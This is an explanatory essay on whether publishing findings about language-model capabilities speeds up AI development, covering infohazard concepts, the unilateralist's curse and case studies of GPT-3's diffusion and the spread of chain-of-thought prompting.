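# Does talking publicly about what language models can do speed up AI? The cases, and the norms against acceleration

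## What it means for talk about AI to speed up AI

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The people who train one rarely know everything it can do, and users and outside researchers keep discovering more after its release. Some of those who study the risks of advanced AI think that publishing such findings can add to the risk, because whatever gets more out of today's models may help others build stronger ones before anyone knows how to control them. They therefore keep certain observations to themselves, and a few organisations have made secrecy a rule. Others think this silence does more harm than good. The dispute is about acceleration, which means bringing forward the date at which AI systems reach a given level of ability.

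Suppose an AI safety researcher is testing a model that anyone can use for a small fee. She notices that it solves far more programming problems when a short script makes it write tests for its own code and revise the code until the tests pass. Nobody seems to have written about this. If she posts it, other safety researchers will learn that the model is more capable than its reputation suggests, as will officials who had relied on that reputation and engineers at every company trying to build something stronger. She can't choose which of these groups reads her post, and she doesn't know whether many other people have already noticed the same thing.

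### What she could disclose

She could just report that the model programs much better than its published scores suggest. She could also describe the method, a loop of writing tests and revising. She could release her code, so that anyone can run it the same afternoon. The company that owns the model could go further and release the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, which would let anyone with the hardware run and modify it. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, adds the choice of audience, since a company can tell the public, screened applicants or a few trusted researchers.

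The dispute over whether talk speeds up AI is about capability observations, which are public statements about what a model can do, or how to get more out of it, by someone who does not release the model itself. Releasing a model's weights raises further questions, especially about misuse, that a forum post about using a model mostly does not.

The distinction between observation and method is not sharp, though, because reporting a result can help others reproduce it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) points out that merely showing that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to succeed in building it. An engineer who reads that a model does much better "with a simple script" knows that such a script exists and that it won't take long to find.

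### Ideas, investment and the case for speaking

Talk could bring stronger AI sooner through ideas, when researchers learn a method or finding and build on it, or through investment, when people learn that AI is more promising than they thought and put in money, staff or computing power. Wasil and colleagues give an example of each. The 2022 paper known as Chinchilla, on how to divide a training budget between model size and amount of data, may have increased the number of groups able to develop powerful models. The release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, appears to have added to the hype, although ChatGPT is a product rather than an example of talk.

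The two routes depend on different people learning something new. Sharing a method doesn't speed up AI if the engineers who could use it already have it, but investors can move money when they hear of something, even if every engineer in the field has known it for a year.

Openness may not speed up research. Bostrom distinguished a general rule of openness from one actor's decision to be more open. A general rule spreads existing techniques faster, but it may also weaken firms' reasons to invest in new ones, since rivals could copy them, and he found the net effect ambiguous. One actor's decision leaves those incentives largely in place, and he thought acceleration more plausible in that case, especially for theoretical work and improvements in process. The researcher with the script closely fits that description. But Bostrom also cites an economic model in which, at least for some parameter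 values, research given away for altruistic reasons crowds out so much commercial research that growth falls.

The risk of acceleration has to be weighed against how useful the finding is to other readers. Outside researchers who know what a model can do can look for its flaws and work out in which settings it is dangerous. Officials who write rules for AI need to know what the rules must address. A developer that underestimates its own system will put too few safeguards on it and be surprised later. The Chernobyl disaster is an old example of the harm such ignorance can do. *Can knowledge hurt you?*, by Liu and Writer, recounts that the Soviet government already knew about flaws in the reactor's design, and that the operators might not have run the safety test that destroyed the plant if they had known too.

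Wasil and colleagues favour tighter publication policies, though they expect these to have little effect on when AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that rivals human performance) arrives. They are more concerned about who receives the findings. Open publication helps every group, including the least careful, and brings more competitors close to the lead, where each feels pressure to cut corners. On this view, a disclosure can do harm even if it doesn't speed up the leading developer. They also stress that a disclosure can't be taken back, whereas someone who stays silent can still speak later. That is true, but the finding may be less useful by then, since an official who needed it in March may have no use for it in September.

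### Infohazards, exfohazards and externalities

Bostrom defines an information hazard, often shortened to infohazard, as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards partly by what is passed on. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a suitably prepared reader can work out. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a particularly potent possibility that was already in the open literature. Because of attention hazards, "it was public anyway" is an incomplete defence. A researcher who finds a trick buried in the replies to an old post and writes it up with a graph brings it to the attention of a field that had, in practice, not seen it.

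Bostrom had a separate category, development hazard, for cases where progress in a field of knowledge creates dangerous capabilities, whether or not an adversary is involved. Fear of AI acceleration mostly falls into this category.

Trying to hide information can also draw attention to it. In 1945 the scientists of the American atomic bomb project published the Smyth report, a general account of how they had built the bomb. According to Liu and Writer, the second public edition left out a few sentences from the first about fission products that had nearly kept the Hanford reactors from working. Soviet researchers noticed the omission and realized that the effect mattered. Bostrom made the same point about clumsy suppression, and his advice was milder than the later use of his term might suggest. He wrote that in many cases the best response is to proceed as though the hazard did not exist,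 because the benefits of information so often outweigh its harms.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, thinks the word "infohazard" covers too much. In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, he wants to reserve it for things the hearer would rather not be told, such as the ending of a half-read novel. Knowing a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials, by contrast, might well benefit the person who knows it, though society would prefer that nobody did. He settled on "exfohazard" for this second kind of information, which is harmless to its holder but harmful if it gets out. One reply to his post defended Bostrom's broader usage, which was already somewhat established in biodefence. In arguments about AI, "infohazard" still usually means information that helps others build stronger systems. Under Yudkowsky's definition the script is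 an exfohazard, since any individual engineer is better off for having it.

Some disclosures that might speed up AI begin as safety work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses the term capabilities externality for a gain in general AI ability that arises as a side effect of improving a safety metric. Truthfulness is one of its examples. A model can become more truthful by being more honest, better calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right) or more accurate, and greater accuracy is greater general ability. The paper recommends that researchers report how much a method improves the safety metric and how much it changes a measure of general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. For anomaly detection (spotting unusual inputs), the paper shows that more accurate image models tend to do better, but that some methods improve detection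 without much gain in accuracy. It treats capabilities as having mixed effects on safety, not as bad in themselves.

That procedure suits a technique with a test score but offers little help with a sentence in a blog post. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a project proposal, reports no known thorough attempt to evaluate the wider trade-off, and suggests that motivated reasoning might explain why researchers were so comfortable with the trade-off.

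### When many people could publish

The forty other people who may have seen the same thing create a problem of their own. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some step alone, everyone wants only the common good, and each judges the value of the step with some error. If the step is in truth harmful, it still happens as soon as one person overestimates it enough. The unilateralist's curse is this tendency for the most optimistic judge to decide for everybody. If each person has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful disclosure for a beneficial one, and *N* people decide independently, the probability that at least one of them publishes is

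1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose a disclosure's true value is −1, and people's errors in estimating it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A lone judge then wrongly judges it beneficial about 16 per cent of the time. With four judges, the chance that somebody publishes is about one half. With ten it is 82 per cent, and with forty it is nearly 100 per cent, even though none of them is reckless.

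Bostrom and colleagues propose several ways to avoid this problem. People can pool what they know before acting, defer to a real or imagined majority vote, or require a higher estimated value before they act. If the true values of such steps are themselves spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, four people do best when each acts only on an estimate above 1, whereas a lone judge would act on any estimate above zero. Pooling is awkward when a finding is dangerous, because consulting widely discloses it.

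In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere could see this too, and at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

The model assumes that people make errors independently. AI safety researchers read the same forums and talk to one another, so their errors are probably correlated, and forty of them may amount to far fewer independent judges. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War, when most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that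 successful defiance may be more memorable, and that the curse could have been a useful correction where other pressures to conform were already too strong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on their concession about history.

Rediscovery is a further difficulty. As more people find something, one of them becomes more likely to publish it by mistake, but publishing it also changes less, because someone else would have released it soon anyway. The exception is a finding that all the others are deliberately holding back.

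### How much time a disclosure might gain

The difference that a disclosure makes, compared with what would have happened without it, is its counterfactual effect. A simple formula gives a feel for the sizes involved. It is illustrative, and the second term in particular is a guess:

time gained = (date others would have found it − date disclosed) × share of progress that depends on it

The delay is multiplied by a share because a better way of using models speeds up only the work that relies on it, and not, for example, the building of chip factories. Suppose that one twentieth of progress over the period depends on the finding. If others would have found it in two months, publication brings later systems forward by 60 × 0.05 = 3 days. If they would have needed two years, it brings them forward by 730 × 0.05, or about 36 days. With a share of one fifth, the same two cases give 12 days and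 146 days.

"Found" has to mean found and shared, since a company that keeps a method to itself has not helped its rivals. For the investment route, the relevant date is when investors would otherwise have learned of the finding, which may be long after engineers did. The formula also treats a month gained now as equal to a month gained when systems are much stronger, though the two may not matter equally. Benefits need the same discount as harms, though perhaps a smaller one, because engineers can find a trick by using the model, while officials mostly depend on someone telling them.

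Whether someone sped up AI by talking about it depends on what they disclosed, who used it, how soon, and what would have happened if they had said nothing. Nobody can observe that last part directly, so the best evidence is usually whether and when other people found the same thing on their own.

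## The publication of GPT-3 and the models that followed

OpenAI showed with GPT-3 what a language model could do, and others then built similar models. The case is unusually well documented because most of the dates are public and several of the people involved have described what they knew and when.

### What OpenAI published and what it kept back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It published a paper but released only a much smaller version of the model, saying it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading news, spam and impersonations. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI did not give acceleration as a reason for this staged release, which would have been a poor way to slow down other developers anyway. In August two graduate students at Brown University released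 their own copy of the full model, trained on computing power that Google gave to researchers for free.

The paper on GPT-3 appeared on 28 May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI had trained it on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-3 could often do a new task, such as unscrambling words, when given a few examples in its input, without further training. The paper described the model's design, training settings and test scores, but OpenAI did not release the weights, training code or training data. From June, people it approved could use the model through an API, which took in text over the internet and returned the model's continuation.

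These choices protected the model, which was expensive to reproduce, but not the idea behind it. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers had published scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls smoothly and predictably as developers increase its size, data and computing power. GPT-3 then showed that lower error brought useful abilities. Toby Shevlane, who interviewed OpenAI staff about both releases, wrote that some researchers worried about AI risk thought the GPT-3 paper was the dangerous part, because it showed onlookers the benefits of scale.

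OpenAI delayed the paper, and this time acceleration seems to have been one of the reasons. A staff member told Shevlane that the delay was something the company could do about AGI, but added that "it's months, it doesn't really count". Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, puts the delay at four months. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before publication, and that testing the model and writing the paper took about three of those months.

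DeepMind, an AI company with the same owner as Google, waited longer. It finished training a model called Gopher in December 2020 and published the paper a year later, which by the same reasoning is a delay of nine months. Geoffrey Irving, the paper's last author, told Cottier that DeepMind had withheld the code and weights to limit the spread of systems that could cause harm, and Cottier speculates that it delayed the paper for the same reason. He thinks both delays probably slowed other developers significantly, though he did not estimate by how much. Waiting also carried the risk that a competitor would publish first, which the OpenAI employee described as a strain.

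### The models that followed

Cottier studied how GPT-3's abilities spread to other developers, which he calls diffusion. He counted a model as GPT-3-like if it was a dense network (one that uses all its parameters for every token) trained to predict text using at least 10^23 arithmetic operations, or FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23. Computing power is an imperfect measure of ability because developers can waste it, so he also compared test results where he could. He traced nine models in detail, including GPT-3 and two weaker models that seemed to come from failed attempts to match it.

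| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Made public | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | May 2020 | |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and Chinese research institutions | 207 | April 2021 | Worse |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178 | August 2021 | Similar |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | December 2021 | Better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 | February 2022 | Worse |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 | March 2022 | Better |
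| PaLM | Google | 540 | April 2022 | Better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 | May 2022 | Similar |
| BLOOM | BigScience, led by Hugging Face | 176 | July 2022 | Similar |

DeepMind had Gopher ready seven months after the GPT-3 paper, sooner than the table suggests. Google took about 18 months to produce PaLM. Meta was the first developer to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed, which took two years. Most of the others changed something, such as the size, the language or the training method. Cottier guesses they did so partly because a new result gets more attention than a copy.

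In a wider survey, he found 13 GPT-3-like models, and he was 85 per cent confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had built one alone. The main obstacle was the cost of computing power, followed by the difficulty of finding engineers who could train models of that size.

### Whether rivals lacked the means or the idea

Neither obstacle applied to DeepMind or Google. Four months before the GPT-3 paper, Google had published Meena, a conversational language model trained with about a third of the computing power used for GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* lists Meena as the first model above 10^23 FLOP since two DeepMind game-playing systems from 2017.

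According to the Rethink Priorities study, the two companies could easily get the engineers, data and computing power, but they seemed not to know how useful such models are or how predictably they improve with scale. Once they knew, they built Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, and Cottier doubts that anything else OpenAI published about GPT-3 made much difference to them. If he is right, the most valuable thing the two strongest competitors in his study learned from OpenAI was what language models can do.

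The evidence for this is mostly a few people's recollections. Irving said that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019, partly for safety research, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". A researcher at an AI safety lab, whom Cottier does not name, thought GPT-3 had led other companies to scale up about a year earlier than they otherwise would have, because it had not been obvious to everyone that scale was the main ingredient. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, partly disagreed. She found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. She said Google clearly had the resources to build such a model first, but she did not know whether it would have been a priority.

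Turc's answer is also consistent with Google's researchers having understood scale well enough while its managers preferred to spend the money elsewhere. GPT-3 could still have changed the managers' minds, but in that case it sped up AI by attracting investment rather than by giving researchers new ideas.

### How much sooner it happened

To estimate GPT-3's counterfactual effect, Cottier began by asking when the field would have expected such a model. The average trend in training computation pointed to a date 25 months after May 2020. The upper edge of that trend, where the most expensive models lie, pointed to a date only 2 months after. The unnamed researcher's remark implied 12 months. He gave these estimates weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2:

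0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

GPT-3 therefore came about 11 months early, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 17 months. This estimate depends a good deal on the weights. Equal weights would give 13 months, and using only the upper edge of the trend would give 2 months.

Cottier then lowered the figure to estimate how much GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models, because Turc had not been surprised and interest in such models had been growing since 2018. He settled on six months, but widened the interval to between 1 and 18 months because he knew almost nothing about what the two companies had been planning. He also estimated that if OpenAI had published neither the scaling laws nor GPT-3, another developer would have taken six months to discover either the laws or a model with GPT-3's abilities.

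The timing of later announcements is consistent with GPT-3's publication having had some effect on other developers. The next GPT-3-like model to be announced was HyperClova, which the Korean company Naver presented a year later, in May 2021. A year is more than enough time to build such a model, so HyperClova and the models that followed it were probably started after GPT-3 became public. But the scaling laws had been public since January 2020, and a rival might have been well into a similar project by May 2020 and then held back a result that no longer looked new. Cottier thought this scenario less than 50 per cent likely, since such a rival would probably have extended the work and published it within six months, and nobody did.

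The six-month gain is for DeepMind and Google, not for the most capable system, since OpenAI was in the lead and already had the idea. The formula from the previous section gives a rough sense of the difference. If half of later progress depended on DeepMind and Google taking large language models seriously, the six months becomes three, and Cottier's interval becomes two weeks to nine months. The half is a guess, and someone who thinks OpenAI would have moved just as fast without serious competition would use a smaller share.

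The leader can also gain when a competitor that it has spurred on publishes something new. In its paper on Chinchilla, in March 2022, DeepMind fitted a formula for a model's prediction error *L*, given its number of parameters *N* and the number of tokens *D* in its training data:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

The formula gives an error of about 2.00 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token, or about 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3. Cottier found that the same error could be reached with the least computation, about 1.05 × 10^23 operations, by training a model with 15 billion parameters on 1.17 trillion tokens. Anyone who read the paper, including OpenAI, could now aim for GPT-3's level with a third of the computing power. How much of that reduction to attribute to GPT-3 depends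 on whether DeepMind would have done the work anyway.

### Publicity, training details, tools and computing power

The Rethink Priorities study ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the biggest factor that made similar models easier to develop or more likely to be developed. Sponsored computing power comes next, and then open-source tools for training large models.

Early users of the API, who had no access to the model's weights, drew far more attention to GPT-3 than OpenAI's paper did. OpenAI wrote the paper to avoid hype and did not publish the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. For six weeks after the paper's release, Google searches for "GPT-3" stayed at 1 or 2 per cent of their later peak. They rose steeply after 11 July and peaked in the week of 19 July. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets from those days and found that the most popular ones showed early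 API users getting the model to write working computer code. Other users were finding prompts that improved its answers.

Whether that attention changed anyone's plans is less clear. Cottier could not tell whether DeepMind and Google had responded to insider knowledge, the paper or the excitement in July. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, so a decision in late July would have left about three months to prepare. That could have been enough time, since Meta later built OPT-175B in an estimated 78 days from start to finish, but no direct evidence shows that the July demonstrations influenced DeepMind.

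Training details mainly helped groups with fewer resources. All nine projects published their model's design and hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. Cottier estimates that knowing all of these cuts the computing cost of copying a GPT-3-like model by 8 per cent, with an interval of 1 to 20 per cent, or about $440,000 for GPT-3. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, based its settings on GPT-3's, which Cottier estimates saved it between two weeks and a month.

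Withholding the rest slowed other groups down. He thinks the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta, which had more engineers, by about two weeks, and that the lack of ready-made training data delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks.

Others gradually filled these gaps. The chip maker Nvidia released Megatron-LM, free software for training a model across many processors, and the developers of Jurassic-1-Jumbo, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM all used it. CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its hardware, gave EleutherAI free computing power, and French research agencies gave BLOOM about €3 million worth of it.

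Computation also became cheaper. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B two years later, and he attributes most of the fall to better chips. That saving would have come even if OpenAI had published nothing.

The leading developers had little use for any of this because they had their own code. Cottier was 90 per cent confident that training code published a year or more after a model would speed up the leaders' later releases by no more than a month. Code, data and donated processors helped others reach the level OpenAI had reached in 2020. That can add to competitive pressure, but it speeds up the development of the strongest systems less than persuading a company with Google's resources to enter the field.

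### EleutherAI's restraint and the lag of open models

EleutherAI originally aimed to replicate GPT-3. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters and took a little under a third of GPT-3's computing power to train. One participant has claimed that the group stopped there partly to avoid bringing advanced AI closer. If so, this is an unusual case of open-source developers giving up a stronger model partly out of concern about acceleration.

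Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, instead told Cottier that the group had run short of computing power and probably could have matched GPT-3 with more processors from CoreWeave. After reading a draft of the study, he put the chance that the team had the necessary talent at 40 to 50 per cent, which Cottier thought was still too high. Both explanations may be true, since members could have had doubts about a larger model that they lacked the means to train. But that lack of means makes it hard to attribute much of the outcome to restraint.

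A full-sized model from EleutherAI would not have been the only one for long, either. Within three months Meta was offering OPT-175B to researchers who applied for it, and within five months anyone could download BLOOM. EleutherAI's restraint could therefore have delayed open access to such a model by a few months at most.

In November 2022, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was 90 per cent confident that nobody could yet freely download a model uncontroversially better than GPT-3. The gap between open and closed models later shrank. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, a 2024 report by Epoch AI, estimated it at about one year. In October 2025 Epoch AI, using a different measure, estimated an average of about three months.

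Both sides of the disclosure debate can use these figures. A short lag may mean that open developers learn quickly from what the leaders reveal, in which case saying less would slow them down. It may equally mean that they would soon make the same discoveries on their own, in which case silence would delay them very little.

### How far the evidence reaches

Cottier spent about 500 hours on the research and consulted about 30 people, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models. This kind of research can establish when a model appeared, what its developers published and which earlier work they used, such as EleutherAI's reliance on GPT-3's settings. The six-month figure is a careful judgement, because nobody can observe what DeepMind would have done in 2020 without GPT-3.

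Cottier acknowledges that many of his estimates span a factor of ten and that many of his conclusions rest on argument and intuition. In the notes to his database, he describes the data as incomplete and says the sources are not necessarily the most reliable available. His selection of cases could also make GPT-3 look more influential than it was. He looked for models that resembled GPT-3 and appeared after it, so a company that read the paper and carried on as before would not be among his cases.

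Patent research has a comparison group, which the history of GPT-3 lacks. During the Second World War, the US patent office placed secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications, many of them in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The inventors could not disclose their work or apply for patents abroad, and the government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross found that secrecy made these inventions harder to commercialise, and reduced and delayed later inventions that built on them. It also appears to have kept the technology out of public view, as the government intended.

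Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu studied a change in the opposite direction in *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2022). Before late 2000, the United States kept patent applications secret until it granted the patent. A 1999 law required it to publish most applications 18 months after filing, about two years earlier than before. They compared American patents with patents on the same inventions in Europe, where the law did not apply. After the change, later patents cited the American ones sooner and more often. Inventors abandoned fewer applications, and highly similar patents overlapped less, both of which suggest that firms were duplicating less of each other's work. Firms in fields where the wait for a patent was one standard deviation longer raised their research spending by 4 per cent.

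Both studies support the basic worry that disclosure helps other people build on an idea sooner, but they provide less evidence about how large the effect would be in AI. A patent application describes an invention in enough detail for a specialist to make it, whereas engineers may learn only where to look from a remark about what a model can do. Citations show that inventors used earlier work, but they don't show whether a whole technology reached a given level sooner. The inventors in the second study also still received exclusive rights once the patent office granted their patents, so publication did not remove their reason to invest. A researcher who posts a better way of using a language model usually has no such right.

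The time scales also differ. The 1999 law shifted the date of disclosure by two years, while DeepMind, Google and Meta had all matched or surpassed GPT-3 within two years of its paper.

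## Chain of thought, from forum posts to reasoning models

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-3 failed most multiplication problems. Soon after its release, users found that it could solve many such problems if it first wrote out the steps. These steps are called a chain of thought, and getting a model to write them often makes its answer more accurate. The idea reached the public through forum posts in 2020, academic papers in 2022 and a commercial product in 2024. People who worry about AI risk have argued over whether it could have spread sooner, and whether that would have sped up AI development.

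Suppose a user asks a model for only the answer to 47 × 23. The model has to produce 1,081 straight away, and it may well write 1,061 instead. If the user sets up a story in which a patient tutor explains the problem to a pupil, the same model might write, as the tutor, that 47 times 20 is 940, that 47 times 3 is 141, and that together they make 1,081. This example is invented, but early users took the same approach.

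The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, offers a simple model of why this works. If a problem takes *n* steps and the model gets each step right with probability *P*, it solves the whole problem with probability

*P*^*n*.

If a model has a 90 per cent chance (*P*) of getting each step right, it completes a five-step task 59 per cent of the time. If *P* rises to 99 per cent, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Writing the steps out raises *P* by turning one hard task into several easier ones. Gwern guesses that getting the same improvement from scale alone might take a model more than ten times larger.

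Gwern also speculates about why models did not do this by default. GPT-3 has no separate memory for a half-finished calculation, so the text it has already written is its only working memory. But people seldom show their working in the kind of text it learned to imitate. Without a prompt that steers it towards explaining, it guesses the answer immediately.

### What the players found in July 2020

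AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model continues the story from whatever the player types. In the summer of 2020 its "Dragon" setting ran on GPT-3, so people could experiment with the model without waiting for OpenAI's approval. Gwern credits the discovery of chain-of-thought prompting to the game's players and to early users of OpenAI's API, and dates it to July.

Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a long list of writing on the subject, includes several posts from that year. Players on 4chan, an anonymous message board, got GPT-3 to reason by talking to Holo, a fictional wise wolf, and got it to do arithmetic in a scenario based on the game *Katawa Shoujo*. A Twitter user called kleptid posted on 17 July. Another user recommended having GPT-3 add its own "internal monologue" in parentheses.

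One of the more detailed accounts is Robertson's *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* (2020), a post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. Robertson wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by adding the first number to the sum of the rest. The opening prompt described the task and continued, "How would I do this recursively? The answer involves two steps." When GPT-3 explained the first step badly, Robertson prompted it again and it recovered. To compute the sum, Robertson used two copies of GPT-3, one to pick out the first number and the other to keep a running total. The procedure was slow, and the model still struggled to add large numbers.

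Robertson was reasonably confident that any patient person with an hour to spare could reproduce this, but a reader who tried could not. With the same opening prompt, the reader got GPT-3 output about counting the items and finding the one at the top of the list, followed by the name of a function that would do the job, but no addition. The reader also failed to reproduce impressive examples from Reddit. Someone else warned that the examples most likely to spread would be those in which a person had done much of the work in the prompt, but thought Robertson had done only a little of that.

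News of the players' experiments also spread beyond gaming boards. In July 2020 an email in *GPT-3, etc*, a post on the popular economics blog Marginal Revolution, described players who were using their own prompts to question GPT-3 about things outside the game. A researcher could have found out in an afternoon what people were getting out of GPT-3 that summer, but would have had trouble telling which results were reliable.

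### The papers

Academic work on having models write out their steps appeared in 2021, including a paper by Nye and colleagues on "scratchpads", in which a model writes down intermediate calculations. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which gave the technique its usual name. They put a few solved problems in the prompt, with the working written out, and the model then worked through a new problem in the same way. In May Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that an instruction such as "let's think step by step" could get a model to do this without the examples.

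Gwern calls the academic work a rediscovery and says that EleutherAI, the group behind GPT-NeoX-20B, had found the technique first. The journalist Alex Reisner went further in an April 2026 *Atlantic* article, where he argued that the AI industry's "reasoning" is a copy of a trick that gamers on 4chan invented in 2020.

The gamers' posts predate the 2022 papers. It is harder to establish that the papers copied them, because the idea is older than GPT-3. In 2017 Ling and colleagues published work on programs that learn to solve algebra problems and explain the solutions. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was at OpenAI when it built GPT-3, cites his 2016 proposal for models to solve harder problems by using chain of thought and breaking tasks into parts. Robertson also called the idea behind the 2020 post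 unoriginal.

The papers did add stronger evidence, however. A forum post showed that a trick had worked for one person, who might have tried twenty prompts and kept the best. Wei and colleagues tested the method on standard problem sets, so readers could compare results with and without the written steps. This case fits what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, the danger of pointing people to something already public. If any disclosure influenced the large developers, it was probably the one with test results, which came a year and a half after the trick was first public.

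The gap also matters to people who want to know how capable a model is. Andy Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the chain-of-thought paper, and concludes that a publicly released model was much more capable than people had thought. He takes this as a sign that developers may be unable to evaluate models reliably before releasing them. That is a fair worry, although some users found the overlooked ability in about two months. After that, the knowledge existed but had not reached the people who would have wanted it. An official who judged GPT-3 by the arithmetic scores in OpenAI's paper would have underestimated it throughout 2021.

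### Whether silence held the idea back

In 2023, staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, used chain of thought to argue for saying less about what models can do. Their post, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, disputes a common argument about overhangs. An overhang is unused potential that a small further effort could turn into a sudden gain in ability, and some researchers think it safer to use up such potential early, so that nobody is caught unprepared. The Conjecture staff answered that using up an overhang means discovering new capabilities faster. They wrote that chain of thought was little known for a few years outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, and that developers began training models to do it once it became public. They concluded that this delay had "drastically slowed down progress".

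Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, asked in the comments why they believed this. Their answer covered both routes by which talk can speed up AI. They said developers had used the idea to train better models, such as Google's PaLM. They also said chain of thought had made models look more impressive and more useful to customers, which brought in attention and money.

Christiano also replied in the comments, disagreeing with nearly all of the post. He doubted that AI Dungeon was the source of the idea. He thought that people building models for maths problems would try written steps anyway, and that they had discussed the idea many times inside the big labs. In his view, it became popular when models became good enough to use it productively. He thought any delay would have almost no effect on when advanced AI arrived, and that whatever effect there was must have come through investment.

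In his own essay later that year, he wrote that chain of thought had appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that people at OpenAI had discussed it before they trained the model. He thought it had failed to spread because few people had access to GPT-3 and because it did not yet work very well.

The Conjecture authors' figure of "a few years" is too long. About 18 months separate the first posts from the paper by Wei and colleagues, and papers on similar methods came out in between. Their claim that people kept the idea from spreading is also weak. When Christiano challenged it, they said they had heard the story from a variety of sources and referred him to a Reddit comment by Gwern. Some people who knew about the technique may well have decided not to promote it. But players had been posting about it on 4chan and Twitter since July 2020, and safety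 researchers could not have held anonymous players to an agreement to keep quiet.

Christiano's account is better supported, though not all of it can be checked. The 2020 posts confirm that several people had found the idea by the end of that summer, but they may not have found it independently, since the players read one another's threads. His word is the only evidence for what OpenAI staff discussed before training GPT-3. Some evidence supports his two reasons why the idea did not spread. In a Reddit thread that Gwern started, one user had applied for API access, heard nothing back, and guessed that OpenAI was being selective. The reader who failed to reproduce Robertson's results is a small example of the technique not yet working well.

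If Christiano is right about OpenAI, the company knew about the technique and had the best access to GPT-3, yet still published arithmetic scores that understated what the model could do. This is awkward for his account, because it means a group can know about a technique without seeing how useful it is. Conjecture had warned against assuming that what seems obvious to one researcher is obvious to everyone, and this case supports that warning.

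### Which models could use it

Model size may be the best evidence on the delay. According to Gwern, prompting for written steps helps only language models with more than about 80 billion parameters. Smaller models do not properly interpret the prompt, and they make too many mistakes along the way. A model that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time will finish a five-step problem correctly only 8 per cent of the time.

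In July 2020, GPT-3 was the only model in Cottier's survey large enough for the trick to work, so almost everyone outside OpenAI who learned it that year could use it only to get better answers from GPT-3. DeepMind was probably the first other developer that could have applied it to a strong model of its own, since it had Gopher for about 13 months before Wei and colleagues published.

This supports Christiano's view that the idea spread when models were capable enough for it to work. By July 2022 PaLM, OPT-175B and BLOOM were all out, and many more researchers had access to a model on which written steps made a difference. But the match in dates isn't conclusive, because the papers by Wei and Kojima and their colleagues appeared in the same few months and would have drawn attention to the method in any case. Researchers also didn't need to own a large model to run such tests. A university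 group with access to GPT-3 could in principle have run them in the autumn of 2020.

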